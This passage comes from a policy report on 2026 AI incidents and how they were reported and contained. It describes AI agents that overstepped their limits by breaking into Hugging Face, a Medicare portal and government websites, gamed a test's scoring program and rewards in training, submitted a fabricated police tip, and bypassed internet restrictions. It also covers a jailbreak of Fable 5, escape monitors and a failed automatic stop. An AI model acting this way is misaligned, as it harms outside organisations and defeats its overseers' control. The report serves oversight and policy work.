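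Attribution therefore took nine days from the first access to Hugging Face's systems, and it depended partly on luck, because the alarm that started OpenAI's investigation was about different actions, aimed at OpenAI itself. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July. Its account of the initial response mentions Hugging Face, the maker of the shared software and several outside advisers, but no government, so officials may have learned of OpenAI's role from the public notice. Once officials know who the developer is, they can ask which models took part, whether those models are still running and who else they reached.

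#### What the investigation added

OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit organisation that tests frontier models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine how the agents had behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe six days of work on OpenAI's premises in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI chose the period they would examine, 7 to 13 July. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July and the company's response from 19 July fall outside that period, so officials have to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of them.

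The investigation complicated the earlier account of the break-in. In July, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) described it as an attempt to get the answers to the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarizes the joint report, says that the agents found a general way to cheat within four hours and then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it. About 1,200 agents used the message board.

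A principal deciding on 20 July whether to demand a shutdown did not need any of this, but it matters more to an official deciding whether the developer may run such tests again, because guarding the answers better might not prevent a repeat. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR concedes a full inquiry into causes could take weeks or months, while a narrower one could give people the basic facts sooner. Anthropic later agreed to give METR an initial eight weeks to investigate Anthropic's own incidents, with access to records from outside the period in which they occurred.

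### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the United States), an OpenAI agent working on a question about medical spending got into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved data, some of it not public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November.

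OpenAI found the breach only when it searched old records after the Hugging Face attack. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August. Twenty-nine days later, at 2.42 am on 10 September, the team emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address where the public reports security flaws.

The email was quite good by the usability tests. The team described what the model had been able to read, said it had found no evidence of access to patients' records, and offered a briefing with supporting evidence. But the email was late and went to the wrong place. Cybersecurity staff found it almost 36 hours later, in a daily sweep of the inbox. They began checking it on Monday 14 September and confirmed the flaw on the 15th. The prime minister's office, the National Office of Cyber Security and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email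 arrived.

The agency's staff could repair the portal and go through its logs, and they had started strengthening its security by the 14th. Only central government could look for the same weakness in other departments, consider whether OpenAI had broken the law, and choose when to tell the public. Meanwhile, government staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready.

The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the incident public on 24 September. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports him saying that nobody was believed to have accessed personal information "at this stage". Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, reports that he complained about OpenAI's delay. He had good reason to complain, but his own government had already received the email by the last two weeks of that delay.

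Nobody appears to have been harmed. But an AI agent had found a flaw in the portal without being asked to, and the people who could fix it didn't know about it for almost three months. Anyone else who found the flaw in that time could have used it.

At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's agents had accessed data within at least five Australian federal and state government websites, and that the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day searching about 50 petabytes of data for other incidents. Kwon said the company had found no further Australian cases, but would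 act if it did. Officials may have to work for a long time with only a provisional answer about the full extent of an incident.

### The visa forms

The visa applications did the least damage of the three incidents and took the longest to come out. A State Department official dated 19 of them to August 2025 and one to May 2026, according to PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026). HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ*, which relies on other foreign reports, dates all 20 to 2026. PJ Media's dates are probably more reliable because it attributes them to the department, though it is an opinionated outlet. If the Greek report is right, the delay for the 19 applications was between five and ten weeks rather than about fourteen months.

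Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its tests in July, after OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face. It started with hacking tests and serious incidents, and looked for minor ones only later. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* quotes a White House statement that the company discovered these incidents in late September. Anthropic told the State Department on Thursday 8 October and the White House on Friday 9 October, and published a report the same day. It did not name the agencies in the report, partly because some had asked it not to. The visa numbers came from the State Department.

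By then the department had little left to decide. The forms were incomplete, so it had not processed any of them. It could still ask whether Anthropic's tests were reaching live government websites, and the company said this activity had stopped.

Another incident in the same report shows why even a small event can need quick notice. On 18 July, a Claude model submitted an invented tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police form. Anthropic found the submission on 28 September and, according to police, told them nine days later, on 7 October. A spam filter had caught the tip. If it had got through, a detective could have been looking for a nonexistent witness, and a one-line warning on 28 September would have been enough to stop the search.

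### Where the time went

The table shows days from the event. For the first case, the count starts on 11 July, when agents first got into Hugging Face's systems. The Medicare count uses Australian dates. The table treats "late September" as the 21st to the 30th.

| Step | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | US visa forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 11 July 2026 | 19 June 2026 | August 2025 (19 forms), May 2026 (one form) |
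| Developer identifies the incident | 20 July, day 9 | By 12 August, day 54 | Late September 2026, about 13 months after the first batch |
| Developer tells the affected body | 20 July, day 9 | 10 September, day 83 | 8 October, about 14 months after the first batch |
| Wait between identifying and telling | Less than a day | 29 days | 8 to 17 days |
| Central government hears | No notice in OpenAI's account of its response | 19 September, day 92 | 9 October |
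| Public hears | 16 July from the victim, day 5; 21 July from OpenAI, day 10 | 24 September, day 97 | 9 October |
| Detailed account appears | 26 August, day 46 | 23 November, day 157 | 9 October |

In the Medicare case, 97 days passed between the breach and the public announcement. OpenAI took 54 days to document the breach and another 29 to tell anyone outside the company. The information then spent nine days inside Services Australia before reaching the prime minister's office, and the public announcement came five days later. For the first batch of visa forms, nearly all of the delay was in detecting the incident. OpenAI and Anthropic found these two incidents while searching their records after the Hugging Face attack, which first became known through Hugging Face itself. If Hugging Face's defences had been worse, officials might have learned of all three incidents later.

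OpenAI's speed in the Hugging Face case is also a little misleading, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was investigating it when OpenAI made the connection. OpenAI could hardly have kept its part quiet for a month. The Medicare portal's operator had noticed nothing, and the developer took 29 days to report what it had found. Three cases cannot prove that pressure explains the difference in speed, but officials should not assume that a developer will report an undetected breach as quickly as one that is already public.

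### What the law would have required

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI all set reporting deadlines. The code is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it did not apply to any of the three incidents, but its terms can still be compared with them.

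SB 53 covers four kinds of "critical safety incident", which the law firm O’Melveny lists. Three involve actual harm:

- someone tampers with or steals a model's parameters, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.

The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to evade the developer's controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena note that New York and Illinois define the term identically.

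| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death, injury or catastrophic harm, or certain deception of the developer | The same definition | A serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model |
| Clock | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours for an imminent threat to life | 72 hours | From learning of the model's involvement: 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
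| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; law enforcement for an imminent threat | New York State | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Hugging Face | No, according to a state official | Probably not, even if it had been in force | Probably |
| Medicare portal | Probably not | Probably not, even if it had been in force | Doubtful |
| Visa forms | No | No | Probably not |

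Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face incident, so whether California law required a report depends on the deception clause. Arnold and Llerena examine its three conditions. The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions, but they may have been using every means available rather than trying to hide anything. The test was meant to measure hacking ability, not to provoke an attack on a real company, so the second condition is arguably met. The third is the hardest to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena conclude that the law arguably did not require a report. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, was firmer, saying at a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according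 to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

Officials want a report to find out whether a model deceived its developer and how dangerous that makes it, but under this clause the duty to report begins only once someone can show both. Even a legally required report may contain little more than a date and a short summary. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI now favours a stronger law.

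The European code would have worked better for the Hugging Face incident. The incident fits the code's cybersecurity category, and the five days would have run from 20 July to 25 July. Whether the code applies is arguable, because the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which it does sell, was also involved. In the Medicare case, it is unclear whether reading some non-public statistics on an Australian website counts as a *serious* breach. The visa forms caused no harm that would obviously qualify.

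#### What a deadline could have saved

If OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach on 12 August and all these rules had applied, notice would have been due by 15 August under New York's 72-hour rule, 17 August under the EU's five-day rule and 27 August under California's 15-day rule. New York's deadline would have brought the notice forward by 26 days, from day 83 to day 57. None of the rules would have shortened the 54 days before discovery, because all three deadlines run from when the developer learns something. For the visa forms, New York's deadline would have saved at most two weeks out of fourteen months. A reporting deadline may even give a developer a slight reason not to search old records thoroughly, unless something else requires it to search them.

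None of these rules would have sent the notice to Canberra either. A report about an Australian portal would have gone to an emergency office in California, to New York State or to the AI Office in Brussels. Arnold and Llerena point out that the AI Act lets the EU share such information with other countries that have confidentiality agreements, and they criticise state laws that restrict the sharing of some of what a state collects. The Australian government is considering mandatory reporting. After the visa disclosure, the White House declared that notification was no longer optional, but it did not name a penalty.

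### Partial notice or verified notice

Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had delayed over Medicare because it wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to the people affected. That is a respectable motive, since a developer that reports too early may name the wrong model, alarm an agency needlessly or reveal a flaw before anyone has fixed it. Rough early figures can also become official ones, as happened with the flow estimates at Macondo. Arnold and Llerena accept that many incidents, including ones like Hugging Face, may not need a full report right away, so that engineers can concentrate on stopping the damage.

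Kwon nevertheless told the inquiry that it is "better to inform even with partial information", and The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports his promise that OpenAI would notify affected parties immediately and then send regular updates. He was apologising to politicians who were considering new regulation, so he had reason to promise a lot, but the facts of the case support him. Services Australia could repair its portal without knowing why the agent had behaved as it did. It needed to know that the portal had a flaw, and OpenAI had documented the incident by 12 August. The agency also had to verify the report, and finished five days after the email arrived. A developer that waits until it is certain leaves the recipient less time for its own checks.

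Hugging Face's announcement of 16 July shows early notice working reasonably well. The company said that it had not finished its assessment, and it lost little by publishing early. Its users could protect themselves, and OpenAI made contact the next day, though about the wrong thing. The announcement should not get credit for the attribution, because OpenAI found the stolen credentials through its own investigation and would probably have called anyway.

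Early accounts of an incident need correcting, as OpenAI's did. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach lists several changes to OpenAI's account, including a later statement that its next model, Astra, was not involved. He argues that such changes do no harm if the company dates them and makes them openly. A principal can then see which facts a decision rested on and whether to revisit it, as the fifth usability test requires.

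It is probably best for a developer to send a simple notice first and a thorough report once the incident is over or when officials ask for it, as Arnold and Llerena suggest for cases where rapid reporting would interfere with repairs. How much the developer must verify before sending the notice should depend on what the recipient will do with it. An agency can change its passwords or take a portal offline on a suspicion, and reverse the step the next day if the suspicion was wrong. Publicly blaming a company or a foreign state is much harder to take back, so it should wait for better evidence. The first notice can also be private. Some of the agencies in Anthropic's report wanted to remain unnamed to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, but that was no reason not to tell the agencies themselves.

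Early notices become harder for officials to handle as the number of incidents grows. OpenAI alone has notified more than 100 organisations, and if every ambiguous alert like the one of 27 June produced a message to a government, officials would soon stop reading them. Company staff have to decide which alerts matter, and outsiders know little about how they decide. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, Rep. Casar's office asked for the internal rules on when staff must escalate an incident to the company's leaders and when they must report it to the government.

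## What a developer can switch off, restrict or repair

Once officials know whose model is involved, they can ask the developer for a containment option, an action that stops or limits harm from an AI system. The system may be available to customers or only to the developer's own staff. The times in the table come from 2026 cases where there are any, and the rest are estimates.

| Option | Who orders it | How long it takes | What it interrupts | Can it be reversed? | How to check it |
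|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend an account | Developer, sometimes at a government's request | Probably minutes, once staff know which account | One customer | Yes, quickly | The same activity does not reappear under another name |
| Remove tool or internet access | Developer | Probably minutes to hours | Agents that run code or browse; plain chat continues | Yes, but restoring it safely can take weeks | Logs show no outside connections |
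| Tighten safeguards | Developer | Under three weeks for Claude Fable 5 | Some harmless requests | Yes | Testers repeat the attack |
| Withdraw a model or return to an earlier one | Developer, or a government with the legal power | Under five hours for Fable 5 | Every product built on the model | Yes, though Fable 5 was away for about 18 days | Outsiders' requests fail |
| Pause training | Developer | About two and a half hours for one run in September | Research, seldom customers | Yes | Hard for outsiders to see |
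| Isolate systems | Whoever runs them | Probably hours to disconnect, weeks to rebuild | Work on those systems | Yes | Testers try to break out |
| Ask a compute provider to act | Developer or government asks; the provider acts | Unknown | Everything on the machines, perhaps other customers' work | Usually | The provider confirms that the machines have stopped |
| Help victims patch | Developer reports the flaw; the software's maker and users fix it | Probably days to weeks | The victim's service during the repair | Seldom necessary | Testers repeat the attack |
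| Give defenders early access | Developer, sometimes with government approval | Weeks | Nothing directly, but general release may wait | Access yes, knowledge no | Defenders count the flaws they have fixed |

Suspending one customer does the least damage. In the spring of 2026 the US government asked Anthropic to cut off a global telecommunications company's access to Mythos, a model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company complied quickly. A suspension fails if the customer has a second account or can borrow a partner's.

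A developer can take away a model's tools quickly, but restoring them can take weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how, immediately after the Hugging Face incident, the company stopped its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then went through the remaining work job by job. On 18 August, about four weeks later, many jobs involving its new model, Astra, were still waiting to move to safer systems.

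A developer can also use a monitor to stop a single task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier, a smaller AI system that watches a model under test for attempts to escape. If it detects one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI planned similar monitoring for Astra's customers, and warned in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the monitoring would sometimes stop legitimate work, including cyber defence. During an attack, it might therefore stop the AI agents that a government's own defenders are using.

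It is much easier to confirm that a model is off than that it has been repaired. In February Anthropic noticed that a model in training was gaming its rewards, so it discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier saved version. This works only if staff know roughly when the fault began. Later in the year, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had not revealed the misbehaviour behind its own hacking incidents. OpenAI's tests also missed failures in a model built for long tasks. According to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company paused internal access after staff saw the failures, then used them to design new tests.

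Other remedies depend on outsiders. OpenAI's agents had exploited JFrog's software in the Hugging Face attack. JFrog then released a new version, and its release notes credited OpenAI with finding eight flaws, as Willison (2026) pointed out on 28 July. JFrog's customers still had to install it. Early access for defenders takes longer to arrange. Anthropic first gave Mythos to 12 American companies, then to about 40 more, so that they could fix their software before attackers found the flaws. The US government approved a further list of 111 organisations. Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 others, which damaged their trust in the company, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite.

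### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 as a version of Mythos with strong safeguards against hacking. Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets round safeguards, and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to the Treasury Secretary. The next day the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw its models, and the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline.

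An export control order then barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its less restricted version for trusted organisations. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5.21 pm Washington time and contained no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably verify users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone and left its other models running. Willison (2026) ran a script that tried Fable 5 about once a minute, and lost access at 9.59 pm, 4 hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived.

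The government had ordered a restriction on foreigners, but Anthropic withdrew access worldwide because it had nothing narrower ready. It also could not have repaired its safeguards in 90 minutes. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company worked with the government on a new classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also stops harmless coding requests more often. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible with current models. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, about 18 days after it was withdrawn.

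Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was too minor to justify any of this. In its tests, several weaker models found the same software flaws, and every model it tried could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but outsiders could repeat the tests, and the government has not published contrary evidence. Based on the public evidence, the jailbreak alone was a poor reason for a worldwide withdrawal. It may not have been the only reason, because the National Security Agency was reportedly pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. The government treated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 more mildly, asking the company to limit access to vetted partners (Sobhan 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

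### The pauses that developers chose

In the summer, OpenAI decided on its own to pause reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level for hacking in its safety framework. The framework also required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

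Smaller training runs and tests continued under stricter controls. OpenAI restarted its largest planned run on 28 August, while some small experiments remained on hold. The new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the model activity it covered.

After its models entered real computer systems during hacking tests, Anthropic chose on its own to pause outside organisations' hacking tests of its unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests. It restarted both with better safeguards. It also stopped the riskier parts of reinforcement learning for "several weeks". Most of that training had resumed by 31 August, but some high-risk exercises were still waiting for human review or a better classifier. Anthropic gave no starting dates, and Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) is based on the company's announcement, so outsiders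 cannot calculate the pauses' exact length.

OpenAI paused again in September. On the 20th, an agent in training found a gap in the company's internet restrictions and used it to put questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes two conditions for ending the pause: OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap, then attack its own system to look for others. It set no date for resuming. The pause did not cover less capable models or use without tools, but it is unclear from the quoted passage whether it covered customers' agents, which a minister whose hospitals relied on them would have needed to know.

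In the September incident, the run should have halted automatically but did not, and staff were confused about whether they ought to stop it. They stopped it manually about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, whereas OpenAI's rule for the most serious alerts allows 30 minutes. Fortune (2026) had described the new tools as triggering the pause automatically. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) called this a failed kill switch in its headline, although only the automatic stop failed.

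### Systems the developer cannot reach

All these options require someone to have control over the copy of the model being used. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but an attacker who has already downloaded the old one has no reason to install it. Officials then have to protect the likely targets or ask hosting companies to remove the copies they can find.

A developer has less control over copies of its model that run on other organisations' machines. It cannot send a shutdown command to a model on an isolated classified network, so the agency that runs the network must stop it, and the developer may never see the logs. Commercial access can also pass through several companies. Vercel, which resells access to many models, suspended Fable 5 on its own service, according to devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public*. In July Anthropic had to restore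 the model on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud platforms separately from its own.

An attacker who loses one developer's model can also switch to a rival's. If Anthropic's tests were right, anyone using the Fable 5 jailbreak could have continued with another company's product. Officials who want to deny attackers an ability may therefore need several developers to act together, which takes longer.

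The last limit on switching off a model is that other people depend on it. Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, by two policy specialists at the charity Good Ancestors, argues that governments should know beforehand who can authorise each response and how it would affect essential services. Having a fallback model helps. When Fable 5 was switched off, Anthropic's error message directed users to an older model, Opus 4.8. That is enough for a hospital only if the older model can do the same work and doesn't have the same fault.

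### One incident, four options

Suppose that at 9 am a developer's coding agents, working for ordinary customers, begin stealing passwords and using them to enter electricity companies' networks. Analysts expect the agents to reach the controls of a regional grid by 9 pm, which gives 12 hours to stop them. The developer alerts the national cyber agency at noon and presents four options at 2 pm. The minister decides at 3 pm, leaving six hours to carry out the decision. The figures here and in the table are invented, except for the withdrawal time, which matches Fable 5's.

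| Option | In effect at | Businesses that lose service | Chance of protecting the grid | What would change the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | 3 pm | None | 10% | Any new intrusion |
| Remove tool access | 4 pm | 5,000 lose coding agents but keep chat | 75% | Intrusions continue after 4 pm |
| Withdraw the model | 7.38 pm | 40,000 | 85% | A repaired model passes the developer's tests |
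| Stop all the developer's agents | 11 pm | 90,000 | 20% | Evidence that only one model is at fault |

Observing would give the analysts a better picture and has no immediate downside, but it uses up time that the other options need. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI let a test continue after an alert in June, and that its agents broke into Hugging Face two weeks later.

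Stopping every agent would finish two hours too late, although it sounds like the safest option. Some of the agents run in customers' own data centres, where the developer cannot stop them. Others are helping the electricity companies find the intruders.

The remaining options are to remove the tools or withdraw the model. Withdrawal offers ten percentage points more protection but would cut off another 35,000 businesses. Neither is certain to work, because the agents may have planted ordinary programs that keep running without the model, and the stolen passwords would still work. The electricity companies should change those passwords whichever option the minister chooses.

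The minister should probably remove the tools. If that fails, the minister must order a withdrawal by 4.22 pm for it to finish by 9 pm, which leaves only 22 minutes to read the logs after the tools are switched off. Engineers should therefore also start preparing the withdrawal at 3 pm. If they can complete two hours of the work without disconnecting anyone, the minister can wait until 6.22 pm to decide, and can cancel the withdrawal if the intrusions have stopped.

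### A mandatory shutdown mechanism

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House on 23 July. It would require some AI companies to be able to stop a model, cut off users, suspend suspicious accounts and shut the whole system down. The bill would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system they host, if developing the system took more than $100 million of computing power.

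If an incident on the bill's list occurred, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, warn users and confirm that it had complied, which the department would then check. A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. Defying the order could cost up to $20 million a day.

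The bill asks each large company to control its own systems, which is a smaller task than building a single mechanism to stop all AI systems. Experts doubt that such a mechanism is possible, according to the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg's summary of an Axios report, and they are correct. Lieu also argues, in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), published by his office, that advanced closed-weight models, whose parameters developers keep private, are already hacking other companies. A mechanism limited to hosted models would still be useful against those, but it would not stop a downloaded copy.

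TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the concern that a sudden shutdown could also stop work at businesses that rely on the models. To limit such disruption, the bill would require the Secretary to consider requiring graduated measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one ability or moving users to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary would also have to weigh the danger of disrupting critical infrastructure. The graduated measures may be the most valuable part of the bill, because the Fable 5 order became a worldwide withdrawal for lack of a narrower option.

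A switch might also fail when somebody needs it, as OpenAI's automatic stop did in September. The bill provides for an audit after an order but does not require drills before one. The department could add drills in its detailed rules. Without them, a company could report a shutdown capability it had never used under pressure.

The bill's list of incidents has a gap as well. It includes loss of control over a model, but only outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a structured test of their hacking ability. The government could argue that the test ended when the agents got out, but OpenAI could argue that the exemption still applied. The published draft is dated 13 July, a week before OpenAI worked out that its agents were responsible, which may be why it does not deal with agents that escape from a test.

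## Warnings about dangerous capabilities

Developers' tests can reveal a dangerous capability before anyone has used it. Officials then need a warning, whereas containment is for a model that is already causing trouble.

A test result goes through several steps before an official can act on it. Researchers find that a model can do something dangerous. Someone confirms the result, since the attacks that models describe sometimes don't work. Someone also judges how severe it is, which depends on who could repeat the attack and at what cost. The developer shares the details with a few people who can check them or begin repairs, and agrees with the government on what to tell everyone else. Finally, someone tells the people at risk what to do, because officials who know only about the danger have no action to order.

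### The cryptography warning of December 2026

Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never been in contact exchange secrets over an open line. Each computer publishes one key and keeps another private. The system is safe as long as nobody can work out the private key from the public one, which would require solving a very hard mathematical problem. RSA, a widely used system, relies on the difficulty of splitting a huge number into its prime factors. Elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects much internet traffic and most cryptocurrencies, relies on a different problem. A large enough quantum computer could solve both problems, though nobody has built one. Governments have therefore been promoting post-quantum cryptography, which uses problems that cryptographers expect quantum computers to be unable to solve too.

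In a joint statement on Saturday 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some current cryptography "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so organisations will probably have to replace the affected methods rather than patch software.

OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses separately, which is some evidence that the result is real, but they did not disclose whether they had found the same one. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NCSC's chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, then told the Financial Times that the discovery was new and valid. A summary in HeadTopics'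 *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* describes this as independent confirmation. That overstates the evidence, because the NCSC got its information from the NSA and neither report mentions British staff reproducing the result.

The NSA also asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and then continue it only in small teams working closely with the agency, LB.ua's *Криптовалюти дешевшають після попереджень АНБ США про ризики шифрування* (2026) reports, citing the New York Times. According to HeadTopics, the request came before rumours about the discovery began. Neither LB.ua nor HeadTopics reports whether the companies agreed to the pause, but the companies later confirmed that they had restricted access to the findings.

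#### Two statements on one day

The public warning came in two texts on Wednesday 2 December. The NSA issued one alone (NSA, 2026) and signed the other, the *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances*, with CISA, which helps protect the country's computer systems and infrastructure, and ONCD, the National Cyber Director's office in the White House. The table also draws on The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) for the joint statement and CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* for the NSA's accompanying advisory.

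| | NSA alone | The three agencies together |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Owners, operators and vendors of national security systems | Industry, other levels of government and the public, with particular attention to critical sectors such as finance, energy and healthcare |
| Judgement | The discoveries, alongside quantum computing, are a "significant threat" | Recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" |
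| Instruction | Speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. List vulnerable systems, assess the risk and replace them; isolate and monitor those that cannot be fixed at once | Government and industry should upgrade faster, with no dates or technical requirements |
| Affected cryptography | Not identified | Not identified |

Reuters could not reconcile the two judgements, and the White House and CISA did not reply to its questions, according to its report in Hindustan Times, *‘Do not ignore this’*. ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* said that the agencies disagreed. This is a little unfair, since the NSA signed both texts, but the two texts give quite different impressions when read separately.

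The two judgements can be reconciled, although this is inference and not something the agencies have explained. The NSA assessed the discoveries together with quantum computing, while the joint statement covered the AI advances alone. The phrase "immediate and widespread" also rules out only a threat that is both, so the joint statement would still be true if the threat were immediate for a few systems, or widespread but some years away.

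The two texts' audiences differ in how long they need to keep secrets. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* explains that these systems carry intelligence, military commands and classified files. The NSA warned that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later. Steve Povolny, an executive at the security company Exabeam, told ITPro that the two texts were therefore "answering different questions". He works for a vendor and did not claim inside knowledge, but an example supports his point. If an embassy sends a cable in December 2026 that must stay secret for 20 years, and someone learns to break its encryption in 2036, an adversary who stored the cable can read it ten years too early. Upgrading the embassy's systems in 2027 would protect only later cables, so each month of delay exposes another month of cables. The same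 discovery would hardly matter today for a message that loses its value within a week.

This explains why the NSA would want its own audience to hurry when no attack was imminent, but less well why technology companies told everyone else to hurry too. Late on 2 December, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle urged organisations to switch as soon as possible. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that he had been briefed on something that was "a big deal" and could not give all the details. But the next day, at a White House meeting about other matters, officials and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google repeated the calmer judgement, according to CNA (2026).

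#### An instruction that already existed

The agencies already had a remedy in post-quantum cryptography, and President Trump had signed an order in June to speed up the move to it. OMB, the White House budget office, told federal agencies in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) to plan the work and start with critical systems. That memorandum excludes national security systems, for which NSA (2026) announced separate measures in the autumn.

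Britain also kept its existing deadline. On 3 December NCSC chief executive Richard Horne told organisations with valuable data or critical systems to finish their most urgent upgrades by 1 January 2031. He said they could immediately adopt the NCSC's recommended settings for encrypted web connections and find out what their cloud provider was planning. A government spokesperson said members of the public only needed to keep their devices up to date, according to CNA's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat but risk not immediate*.

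Governments answered a new discovery with a programme they had prepared for another danger, which is consistent with Allison's account. They were lucky that it fitted. According to the companies, the post-quantum standards rely on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. If the models had broken the post-quantum standards instead, officials would have had no finished substitute to order.

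On Monday 30 November, two days before the warning, Anthropic had published research on a theoretical quantum attack against lattice problems, the mathematics behind two of the new standards. Many people briefly thought the research and the warning were connected. In The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026), the investor Nic Carter guessed that either a laboratory had found a faster way to attack the older systems on ordinary computers or the NSA was worried about the lattice work. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reports that a US official ruled out the second explanation, telling the Wall Street Journal that the warning concerned a different discovery. The official would not name the companies involved.

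#### The market's reading

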